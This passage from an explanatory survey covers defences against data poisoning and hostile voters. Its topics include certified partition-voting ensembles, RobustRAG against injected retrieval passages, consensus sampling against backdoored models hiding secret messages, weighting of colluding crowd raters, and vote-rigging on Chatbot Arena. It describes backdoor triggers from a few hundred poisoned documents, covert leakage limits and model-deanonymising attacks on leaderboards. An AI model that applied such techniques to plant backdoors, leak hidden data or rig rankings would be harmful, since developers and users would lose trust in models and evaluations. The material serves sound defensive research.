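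Direct questions worked much less well when the attitude appeared only after a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see normal behaviour, and can't try every possible phrase. Manoj and Blum's robust loss is a different kind of check, which could warn a developer about poison without revealing the trigger. In their test on handwritten digits, the loss rose during training as the share of poison increased. But that test allowed only small changes to an image, and nobody has an equally clear list of possible triggers for a language model.

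An audit also usually can't identify which training examples caused a problem, so Draganov and colleagues recommend combining it with records of where the data came from and checks on the dataset as a whole. If an audit flags a behaviour, a developer can use the records to retrain without one supplier's data and see whether the behaviour disappears. The records can also help with filtering before training, since 250 documents that each look ordinary may be suspicious if they all come from one new website.

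A reputable source can still contain poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large public training set. In the largest model's training data, 250 documents made up less than a thousandth of that share. Source records are also less useful if an attacker spreads the poison over many seemingly unconnected sources.

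## Can separating the sources and voting give a guarantee?

The defences so far try to recognise poison or limit its pull on an average. Another approach is to make sure that each poisoned example can influence only one small part of a system, and then count how many examples an attacker would need. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turn this into a guarantee for individual predictions:

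1. Split the training data into *k* separate parts. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on an example's own content, decides which part the example goes into.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, let every model vote and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder as the part number. Assigning examples by their position in a list would not work, because inserting one at the top would move all the later ones into different parts. Training must also give the same model every time it runs on the same data, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

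### Deriving the certificate

Suppose 50,000 training examples are split into 250 parts of about 200 each. For one photograph, 180 models vote "dog", 50 vote "cat" and the other 20 vote for something else. Inserting or deleting a training example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, it moves a vote from "dog" to "cat", which cuts the lead from 130 to 128.

After 64 such changes the vote is 116 to 114, and "dog" still wins. After 65 it is 115 to 115, and "cat" wins if it comes first in the fixed order. In general, the number of changes that a prediction is certain to withstand is

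(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. Here that is 129/2, or 64, which is about 0.13 percent of the data. This number is the prediction's certificate. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The photograph's certificate therefore covers only 32 altered examples.

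The derivation holds whatever the poison looks like, because it assumes that one bad example is enough to make a model vote however the attacker wants. It also works in both directions, so a defender with only the poisoned data can count the votes and know that the clean data would have given the same answer, if the attacker made at most 64 changes. The defender doesn't need a trusted set, but does need some reason to believe in that limit. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction would stay the same, so the prediction may still be wrong.

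The models' errors don't have to be independent either. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, had already used the same counting argument for a different problem, where an adversary corrupts some of the measurements that a trained classifier receives. They gave each voter a separate group of measurements, so that one corrupted measurement reaches only one voter, and pointed out that the voters may then be highly correlated. In one test with 25 voters, the error rate was about 6 percent, and by the counting argument, corrupting any five measurements could raise it to at most about 10 percent.

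The certificate can also cover backdoors, because a defender can count the votes on a photograph that contains the trigger and apply the certificate to that photograph. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this helps only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

The argument also holds if the unit is a supplier rather than a single example. If the hash used the supplier's name, all of a supplier's data would go into one part, and a hostile supplier could change only one vote however much data it sent. But this depends on knowing who the suppliers are. An attacker with 65 accounts that look unrelated could change up to 65 votes.

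### The price in accuracy

Each model in the example learns from only 200 images, and a vote of 180 to 50 is much better than usual for such models. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
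|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Splitting the data into more parts means an attacker has to change more votes, but it also makes the models weaker and the leads narrower. The benefit outweighs the harm on the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, however, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the typical certificate.

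Five changes are 0.01 percent of CIFAR-10. The attack by Geiping and colleagues altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes, so the guarantee only covers attacks far smaller than those researchers have already carried out. The larger attacks might still fail against the vote. The figures are also cautious because they assume the attacker can aim all the changes at each test image separately.

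The split reduces accuracy most on rare cases. If 100 of the 50,000 photographs show an unusual breed of dog, about two thirds of the 250 models will be trained on no photographs of that breed.

The trade-off is much better when an attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and take only its labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, each model had 50 labels, but the vote was 89.0 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images would survive 392 changed labels. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, a specialised version was 95.5 percent accurate, and all its correct answers would survive 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. That is 46 percent, close to the limit of one half for any majority rule. But the guarantee assumes that the images are clean, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds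 new ones.

### Letting the parts overlap

Bagging, an older method, gives each model its own random sample of the data. One example can land in several samples and influence several models, and the resulting certificate holds only with a certain probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results for CIFAR-10. With ten poisoned examples, methods that split the data into separate parts guaranteed a correct answer on more than 46 percent of test images, while methods based on random samples did so on less than 40 percent. With twenty, the figures were about 34 percent and less than 25 percent. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the methods based on random samples cover a somewhat wider range of attacks. Their guarantees also have a 0.1 percent chance of error for a test set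 of fixed size, and that chance grows as a deployed system handles more inputs.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, also reuses examples, but in a fixed pattern. To match the 250 parts above, one could cut the data into 1,000 parts of 50 examples and train 1,000 models on four parts each, using each part for four models. Every model still sees 200 examples, and every example still reaches one in 250 models.

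The advantage comes from counting the damage more exactly. With separate parts, an attacker can always target a model that votes for the winner, so each poisoned example cuts the lead by two votes. In the overlapping version, a poisoned example reaches a fixed group of four models, which may already disagree. If two of them vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for a third class, switching all four to the runner-up cuts the lead by 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes instead of 8. The certificate assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging groups, but even those may reduce the lead by fewer than eight votes each. Compared with separate parts, the overlapping version raised the share of guaranteed correct answers by up to 3.05 percentage points on the digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. In this example, it requires training and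 running four times as many models.

Changing how the models vote also helps. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which all the models choose between the two leading classes, so models that first voted for another class can still affect the result. Combined with a boosted version of the original method, this improved on the best earlier certificates by around 12 to 27 percent.

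Methods of this kind may have little room left to improve. If a learner needs *n* examples to be accurate, a dataset of *N* examples can supply about *N*/*n* useful voters, and an attacker needs to change up to half of those voters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues for the unproven conjecture that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor, provided the voters learn from as few examples as possible.

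### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

A vote among *k* models can never guarantee protection against more than *k*/2 changes to the training data. This is a serious limit for language models, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A guarantee against 250 insertions would take at least 500 models. If the training text of the largest model in those experiments, which had 13 billion parameters, were split evenly among 500 models, each would get about 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of text to parameters, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters.

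Counting votes is pessimistic, however, because it assumes that a single corrupted example can change a model's vote. In Souly and colleagues' tests, even 100 corrupted documents failed to compromise a model. If the same held for an ensemble of eleven models, an attacker would have to get between 100 and 250 documents into the training data of each of six models, or 600 to 1,500 in all. This suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that a few large models could offer more protection than counting votes can prove.

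*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) makes part of this argument rigorous. It calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand and uses those numbers in the count. With robust models, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. In tests of single models, it also found that splitting the data doesn't always show how robust a type of model is. The exact calculation applies to very wide neural networks, though, and only to attacks on labels.

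For text, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trained 20 language models on separate parts of a set of preference pairs and had them vote on each token. The attack manipulated 10 percent of the pairs in order to inject a chosen subject into the model's answers. These are its success rates against a model with a billion parameters, at the lower of two settings for randomness:

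| Subject | One model | Vote of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% |

A count of 20 votes can guarantee protection against at most ten changes, so the protection here goes well beyond the guarantee. This is possibly because a model that mentions Starbucks in a quarter of its answers won't usually do so at the same point as most of the others. An attack designed to make the models insert the word at the same point might work better.

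Other recent work certifies a single model trained in the ordinary way. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general method that gives exact answers for unmodified training procedures. Exact answers are likely to require a lot of computation, since *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding how much poison it takes to change one prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes its certificates for the training process as complementary to voting and suggests combining the two.

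All of these certificates concern a fixed dataset. A system that keeps learning from its users faces an attacker who can watch how it responds and choose the next false example accordingly. The number of false examples also keeps growing, so a guarantee against 64 of them eventually stops applying. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give what they believe is the first general certificate for this case. They assume that each new data point is false with probability ε, and that the adversary can choose the false points, within set limits, after seeing everything the learner has done.

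Their method is not a vote. It gives every possible state of the model a score, and looks for a number *C* such that, whatever the state and whatever the adversary sends,

current loss + expected change in the score ≤ *C*

Over a long run the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed *C*. Any score gives a valid bound, and the task is to find one that makes *C* small. Bose and colleagues find such scores for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers. On simple image tasks with 1 to 5 percent of the data corrupted, every attack they tried did less damage than the certificate allowed. They also tested the certificate on a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find an answer, but they leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

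### One answer per passage

The counting argument also applies to documents that a model reads while answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection such as the web for passages about the user's question and gives a language model both the question and the passages. One malicious passage among ten can determine the answer, because the model reads them all together.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Suppose an attacker gets one malicious passage into the ten that the search returns, pushing out the lowest-ranked honest one. Of the nine honest passages left, five lead the model to answer "Everest", two to "K2", and two to "I don't know". The attacker can add one vote to "K2", which still loses by five to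 three. With multiple-choice questions, an answer is safe whenever its lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of malicious ones.

Free text is harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this:

- It extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages.
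- It builds the answer one token at a time. For each token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns after reading each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so a malicious passage has limited influence on the total. If no token has a clear lead, the system can use the one that the model would choose without any passages.

The table shows the percentage of questions that a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly using the keyword method, on two sets of 100 questions. The attack places instructions in one of the ten passages.

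| Questions | No attack, no defence | No attack, RobustRAG | Attack, no defence | Attack, RobustRAG | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 61 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 2 | 55 | 31 |

The last column covers any attack that uses one malicious passage, including attacks by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. On multiple-choice questions, the same model was guaranteed to answer 69 percent correctly, and its accuracy without an attack fell only from 79 to 78 percent. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

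The system still gave the malicious answer in up to 15 percent of cases. The keyword threshold probably explains some of these. For short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. If only five passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so a keyword from the malicious passage is kept.

The guarantee shrinks as the number of malicious passages grows and reaches zero at five out of ten. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody could answer reliably from passages alone if the malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones. There may be few useful ones, since some honest passages won't contain the answer. If only one honest page answers a question, a single malicious page makes a guarantee impossible. Xiang and colleagues consider small numbers of malicious passages realistic for web search, assuming the search engine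 is trustworthy and an attacker can't take over all the top results. That seems fair for popular subjects, but less so for obscure ones, where an attacker could publish several of the few relevant pages.

Answering from each passage separately also prevents the model from combining facts that appear in different passages. Grouping passages helps, and in one test groups of three removed a 7-point loss of accuracy. But larger groups weaken the guarantee, because one malicious passage then compromises the whole group.

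*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples many groups of three from eight retrieved passages and combines the model's internal representations of them. Its default test poisons one of the eight passages. Each group has a 37.5 percent chance of including that passage, so most groups are clean. With two poisoned passages, 64 percent of groups would include at least one, so a simple majority of the groups would no longer be enough. If each passage voted separately instead, two poisoned passages would control only two of the eight votes.

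### Repeated answers from one model

An easier way to get many votes is to ask the same model repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes self-consistency as a method that samples several lines of reasoning and selects the most consistent answer to reduce logical errors. It can correct errors that occur in some samples but not in most.

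The certificate for ten isolated passages relies on one malicious passage changing only one vote. If the model instead reads all ten passages before producing each of ten samples, that passage can change all ten votes, so the vote count gives no guarantee.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for what more samples can do. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the chance that a sample is right differs from one half by at least γ. With *m* samples, the majority agrees with the model's more likely answer with probability at least

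1 − e^(−2*m*γ²)

If a poisoned passage lowers the chance of a right answer to 40 percent, γ is 0.1. One sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, but the majority of 100 samples is wrong at least 86 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,000 almost always. If the poison lowers the chance only to 70 percent, the majority of 100 samples is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Self-consistency therefore protects against weak poison, but once the poison makes each sample more likely to be wrong than right, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

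Test-time reinforcement learning goes further and trains the model on its own majority answers. *TTVS* (2026) describes the procedure. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The method is attractive because no one has to supply the correct answers.

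This is a consensus filter whose output changes the voters. If six of ten samples give the same wrong answer and four give the right one, the six are rewarded. The wrong answer's majority then grows, and the model may eventually stop producing the right answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names this failure in its title. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the method often leads to confirmation bias.

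That research concerns mistakes that models make without any attack. But the reward depends only on agreement, so an error caused by poison would receive the same reward. A bad passage that would otherwise spoil one answer could then have a lasting effect on the model. Some proposed remedies, such as giving more weight to confident answers, still rely on the model's judgement, which the same poison may have distorted. Checking answers with an external tool, for instance by running a calculation, is more promising because it adds information from outside the vote.

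### Consensus sampling across several models

Votes from different models are more likely to be independent, but long answers from different models are almost never identical, so there are usually no matching answers to count. Kalai and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that the models assign to the same answer. They focus mainly on harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

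Consensus sampling takes *k* models and a limit *R* on the number of attempts. It assumes that at least *s* of the models are safe, but it doesn't require identifying which ones, and the others may do anything.

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce a candidate answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have given that answer.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
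4. If the method rejects the candidate, try again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three give a candidate probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the method accepts it 95 percent of the time. If the unsafe model gives its own candidate a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each give it 0.000001, the method accepts it about once in 100,000 times. The unsafe model can't raise this figure, because the numerator uses only the lowest probabilities. But the method can't distinguish a brilliant answer that only one model would give from a malicious one, so it will usually reject both.

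The guarantee has a short proof. In any one attempt, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average probability of all *k* models times the acceptance rate, which comes to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the *s* safe models. Adding this up over all the unsafe answers and over *R* attempts gives

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ *R* × the average risk of the *s* safest models

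If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing something harmful, the total risk over ten attempts is below one in 100,000. Nobody has to define what counts as harmful, because the bound holds for every possible set of bad answers.

How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models' answers overlap. An overlap of 1 means that they give every answer the same probability, and 0 means that they have no answers in common. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* attempts is at most 0.9^*R*. This limit is 35 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after 44, but by then the risk bound has also grown to 44 times the safe models' risk. The overlap is often large for yes-or-no questions. For long free text, Kalai and colleagues warn that it may shrink exponentially with length, so that the method would abstain nearly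 every time even if all the models were harmless. The limit on abstention also requires a majority of the models to be safe. If the only safe model is outnumbered, the risk bound still holds, but the other models can force the method to abstain.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less. When every attempt has failed, one version returns one of the rejected candidates with probability one half. Kalai and colleagues' proof doesn't cover answers chosen this way.

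The experiments are small. In one experiment, two ordinary sources and one malicious source produced images for 30 prompts, and the malicious source hid a made-up credit card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12 percent. The malicious source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others 0.

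The method limits a malicious model to leaking at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits per answer. With four attempts (*R* = 4), that is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 29 answers. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so a system that answers thousands of questions could leak much more.

Shared flaws weaken the bound. If the safest models all have a 10 percent chance of giving the same harmful answer to some prompt, the bound for ten attempts is 100 percent, which is no protection. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models to get it through. With three models, two of them assumed safe, that means two models.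 This is difficult if the developers collect their data separately, but if they all train on the same public web text, the same 250 documents could reach all three models.

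## Can agreement among human raters expose hostile ones?

Human raters can vote on a label, as models can. Developers often pay strangers on crowdsourcing sites to label data. Any one of these raters may be careless, so developers ask several people to label each item and keep the most common answer.

Suppose five raters, drawn at random from a large pool, label each of 10,000 messages as spam or legitimate. A fifth of the pool is hostile and always gives the false answer, while honest raters are always right. Hostile raters decide an item when they hold at least three of its five seats, which happens with probability

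10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

About 580 messages, or 5.8 percent of the items, get a false label. If honest raters make mistakes 10 percent of the time, hostile raters can also win with only one or two seats, because honest raters' mistakes can complete the majority. The majority is then wrong on 13.8 percent of items, compared with 0.9 percent if there were no hostile raters.

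### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A simple majority vote gives every rater the same weight. A common improvement gives more weight to raters who have usually agreed with the consensus. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated a crowd of ordinary, expert and hostile raters and found that this weighting raised accuracy from 71 to 78 percent. Their hostile raters acted independently of one another.

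The best-known method of this kind dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the labels and the raters' accuracy together:

1. Start with the majority answer for each item.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those labels, and estimate how often the rater gives each answer when a given label is the true one.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
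4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

If two labels are equally common and a rater is right with probability *p* on either, the rater's vote has weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4. A rater who guesses gets zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the model treats their vote as evidence for the other answer.

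This method handles the hostile raters in the example well because they agree with the majority on only 18 percent of their items, compared with 97 percent for honest raters. It soon reverses their votes, and can even correct most of the items on which they had a majority. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013) point out in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* that a crowd can become more accurate this way than if none of its members were malicious, because a consistent liar's answers show which options are wrong.

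But this only works if the method can tell who is lying. Suppose the same five people give every message one of two labels, and three of them always choose the wrong one. Starting from the majority answer, the method estimates that the three liars are always right and the two honest raters always wrong. The answers can't reveal the mistake, because they are exactly as probable if the two labels are swapped everywhere in the estimates and each rater's accuracy *p* is replaced with 1 − *p*. The method needs information from another source, for example that most raters are honest.

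Even that may not be enough. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 percent of people confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It is Harrisburg.)

### Choosing items and opening accounts

The 5.8 percent figure depends on random assignment and on each person having one account. This table shows how it changes when honest raters are always right:

| Situation | Items that hostile raters decide |
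|---|---|
| 20% hostile, five raters per item | 5.8% |
| 20% hostile, eleven raters per item | 1.2% |
| Each hostile person opens one extra account | 21% |
| Each hostile person opens four extra accounts | 60% |
| 20% hostile, five raters per item, free choice of items | up to 33% |

In the last row, hostile raters supply 10,000 of the 50,000 ratings. If they supply exactly three ratings on each item they target, they can decide 3,333 items of their choice. To decide only 100 items, they need 300 ratings, or 0.6 percent of the total.

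Hostile raters who choose which items they rate can also defeat the accuracy estimates. If three of them rate each item they choose, they form the majority on it, so they appear to be 100 percent accurate. Honest raters disagree with the majority on every item they share with the hostile raters, so they appear to be 83 percent accurate.

Extra accounts have a similar effect once they give hostile raters more than half of the pool. With four extra accounts each, hostile raters hold 56 percent of the accounts, and a method that starts from the majority answer will tend to treat honest raters as liars. Kurve and colleagues note that online reputation systems are vulnerable both to fake accounts and to people who abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one.

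### Careless raters and colluding raters

Collusion means coordinated answers from accounts that appear to be separate. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) compared the effects of collusion and carelessness. They added artificial raters to four real datasets of language tasks, each with 34 to 164 raters, until the artificial raters supplied half of all the labels.

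On the original data, estimating each rater's accuracy usually helped. When raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, with five labels per item, majority voting was right 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for the Dawid-Skene method and 89.4 percent for GLAD, a related method that also estimates each item's difficulty. Dawid-Skene and GLAD also withstood the addition of spammers who answered at random.

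The added colluders also answered at random, but they all gave the same random answer to each item. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and GLAD then all lost significant accuracy on all four datasets. In a task with two possible answers, these colluders were right half the time, so individually they were no less accurate than the spammers.

Their agreement with one another did the damage. Two honest raters who are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68 percent of items:

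0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Two colluding raters agree on 100 percent of items. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, so it can account for such close agreement only by estimating that both are highly accurate.

Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to raters who answer many items. But their artificial colluders answered every item, which made them easy to single out. Colluders who answered a typical number of items would probably keep most of their weight.

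Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for collusion in how often raters agree. Suppose a colluder agrees with honest raters half of the time, which suggests that the colluder is guessing. Two raters who guess independently should agree with each other half of the time, so two who always agree must be coordinating. The method separates raters whose rates of agreement are consistent with independent errors from the rest. It still needs either an honest majority or one rater known to be trustworthy to decide which group is honest.

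The simulation had 60 raters and 5,000 items, each with three possible labels. The colluders all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene method quickly fell to about 50 percent, as expected if the colluders determined the label of nearly every item they targeted. Majority voting lost accuracy more slowly, so estimating each rater's accuracy, as Dawid-Skene does, was worse than counting all votes equally. The new method, which was given one trusted rater, did better than the others for most proportions of colluders.

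The method was less reliable when the colluders imitated honest raters by making ordinary, independent mistakes on the items they weren't targeting. With 30 percent of raters colluding, it detected them if they corrupted many items, but if they corrupted only a few, it put all the raters in one group and found no adversaries.

### The rater who lies on ten items

An average accuracy score has the same weakness. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 reviews, is right 90 percent of the time when trying, and lies about the ten reviews of one company. The expected accuracy is 0.9 × 990/1,000, or 89.1 percent. Chance moves a score based on 1,000 items by about one percentage point, so the score doesn't distinguish this rater from an honest one who is right 90 percent of the time. A method that weights votes by accuracy will give the ten lies almost as much weight as the honest rater's votes.

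The rater's accuracy on that company's reviews is zero, but a developer would have to know which company to check. Three such raters on the same review would also form a false majority, and the two honest raters would appear to be wrong.

Kurve and colleagues describe a similar strategy, in which a "crafty" rater answers easy items correctly and gives wrong answers only on harder ones. Honest raters often disagree about hard items, so the wrong answers would stand out less. Their mathematical model includes this rater, but their experiments cover only simpler adversaries who answer wrongly whenever they know the right answer.

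### Test questions

Developers can also mix in test questions whose answers they already know. This quickly exposes careless raters and those who always lie, even without an honest majority.

Test questions are much less effective against a rater who lies on only ten items. If a random 5 percent of the items are tests, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten is a test. If one is, the rater gets a single test question wrong, which honest raters also do. Burke and Klein add that a rater's performance on test questions may not be typical of their later work. Tasks such as translating a paragraph may have no single right answer to test against.

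Test questions also have to be hard to recognise. Kurve and colleagues assume that raters can't tell which questions are tests, so a malicious rater can't behave differently on them. This assumption may often be false. Good test questions are expensive to write, so developers have a reason to reuse them, and colluders who compare the questions they were given may notice repeats. Questions with unusually clear answers may also stand out among ambiguous ones.

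A safer approach is to wait until all the ratings are in, then have an expert answer a random sample of the ordinary items. Raters cannot recognise the test questions because they have not been chosen yet. But each expert answer tests only the five people who rated that item. Testing 1,000 raters on 20 items each would take at least 4,000 expert answers, while 20 reused questions could test everyone.

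### Guarantees from a few trusted answers

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that checking afterwards can take far fewer expert answers if the method pools information across raters. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, for example the top tenth. Some fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave. The method has four steps:

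1. Assign items to raters at random and collect the ratings.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the top group, including items that the rater never saw. This is possible because reliable raters roughly agree, so their lists should be nearly the same.
3. Have the manager rate a small random sample of items.
4. Find the raters whose estimated lists best match the manager's ratings, and combine their lists.

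Step 2 allows every rater the same number of top items. Otherwise a spammer could gain influence by giving half the items the highest rating when only a tenth deserve it.

The manager's ratings are essential if fewer than half of the raters are reliable, because hostile raters could then copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, but with the items shuffled, so that they praise the wrong ones just as consistently. A few trusted ratings are enough to choose between the groups, as with the clusters of temperature readings earlier.

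If β is the fraction of items in the top group and ε the permitted loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the required numbers of ratings are of the order of

- 1/(βα³ε⁴) for each rater
- log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) for the manager

If there are as many raters as items, the number of items that each rater and the manager must rate doesn't grow with the size of the collection, but it can still be very large. For example, if half of the raters are reliable, half of the items are good and the permitted loss is 0.2, each rater has to rate about 10,000 items and the manager about 150, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for raters is probably higher than necessary.

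The reliable raters don't have to be very accurate. When items are either good or bad, matching the manager 60 percent of the time is enough, as long as the raters' errors are independent. But the proof requires random assignment, so it doesn't cover raters who choose their own items. It also covers only average quality, so even with a permitted loss of 0.01, ten of 1,000 selected items could be worthless, and those might be the ten an attacker cares about.

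In Zeng and Shen's method for crowds with a hostile majority, described earlier, a trusted expert is consulted whenever the majority for an answer is too small to be safe. Colluders therefore either reveal themselves or have to answer correctly.

In the earlier example, with 30 percent of raters honest, a majority above 70.3 percent was enough in theory. But the method uses only a sample of raters for each item, so by their formulas it requires 92.6 percent. For a set of 10,000 items and a 1 percent chance of failure, it needs about 120 raters per item instead of five. Each expert answer removes at least 3.7 percent of the remaining raters. After about 20 such answers, the honest share rises from 30 to more than 70 percent, and the method can use ordinary majority voting.

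The method needs only twenty expert answers, but the expert has to be right every time and each question must have a definite answer. It also wouldn't work if the raters it dropped could return under new names.

For a single decision, there may be no past answers to judge the raters by. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study this case for yes-or-no reports when at most *k* of the experts are hostile. They prove that the rule with the lowest worst-case average error is a trimmed mean, which discards the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest. With five experts and *k* = 1, four "yes" reports produce a certain "yes", and three produce a probability of two thirds. The extra error caused by hostile experts depends on their share *γ* rather than their number, and grows roughly as *γ*/(1 − 2*γ*). Ignoring constants, this is 0.125 when 10 percent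 of the experts are hostile and 2 when 40 percent are. The proof applies only while the hostile share is below a limit that depends on how informative the honest reports are.

### Votes in public rankings of language models

Public rankings of language models also depend on votes from strangers. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) shows a user two responses to a prompt without naming the models, and the user votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

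e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*)

Each user normally writes a new prompt, so there are no repeated labels to compare. The main safeguards, random pairing and anonymity, are meant to stop voters from choosing which model to help.

Anonymity turned out to be weak. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise most of the tested models with more than 95 percent accuracy, given suitable prompts. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be present:

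| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 5th | 1,315 | 82,000 |

An attacker can change a model's rank by voting on matchups between two other models, because the rank also depends on rivals' scores. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated this using about 1.7 million real votes and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. In *InterPol* (2026), moving a model from fifth to first took 45,800 interactions when the attacker only voted for it, and 22,200 when the attacker also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

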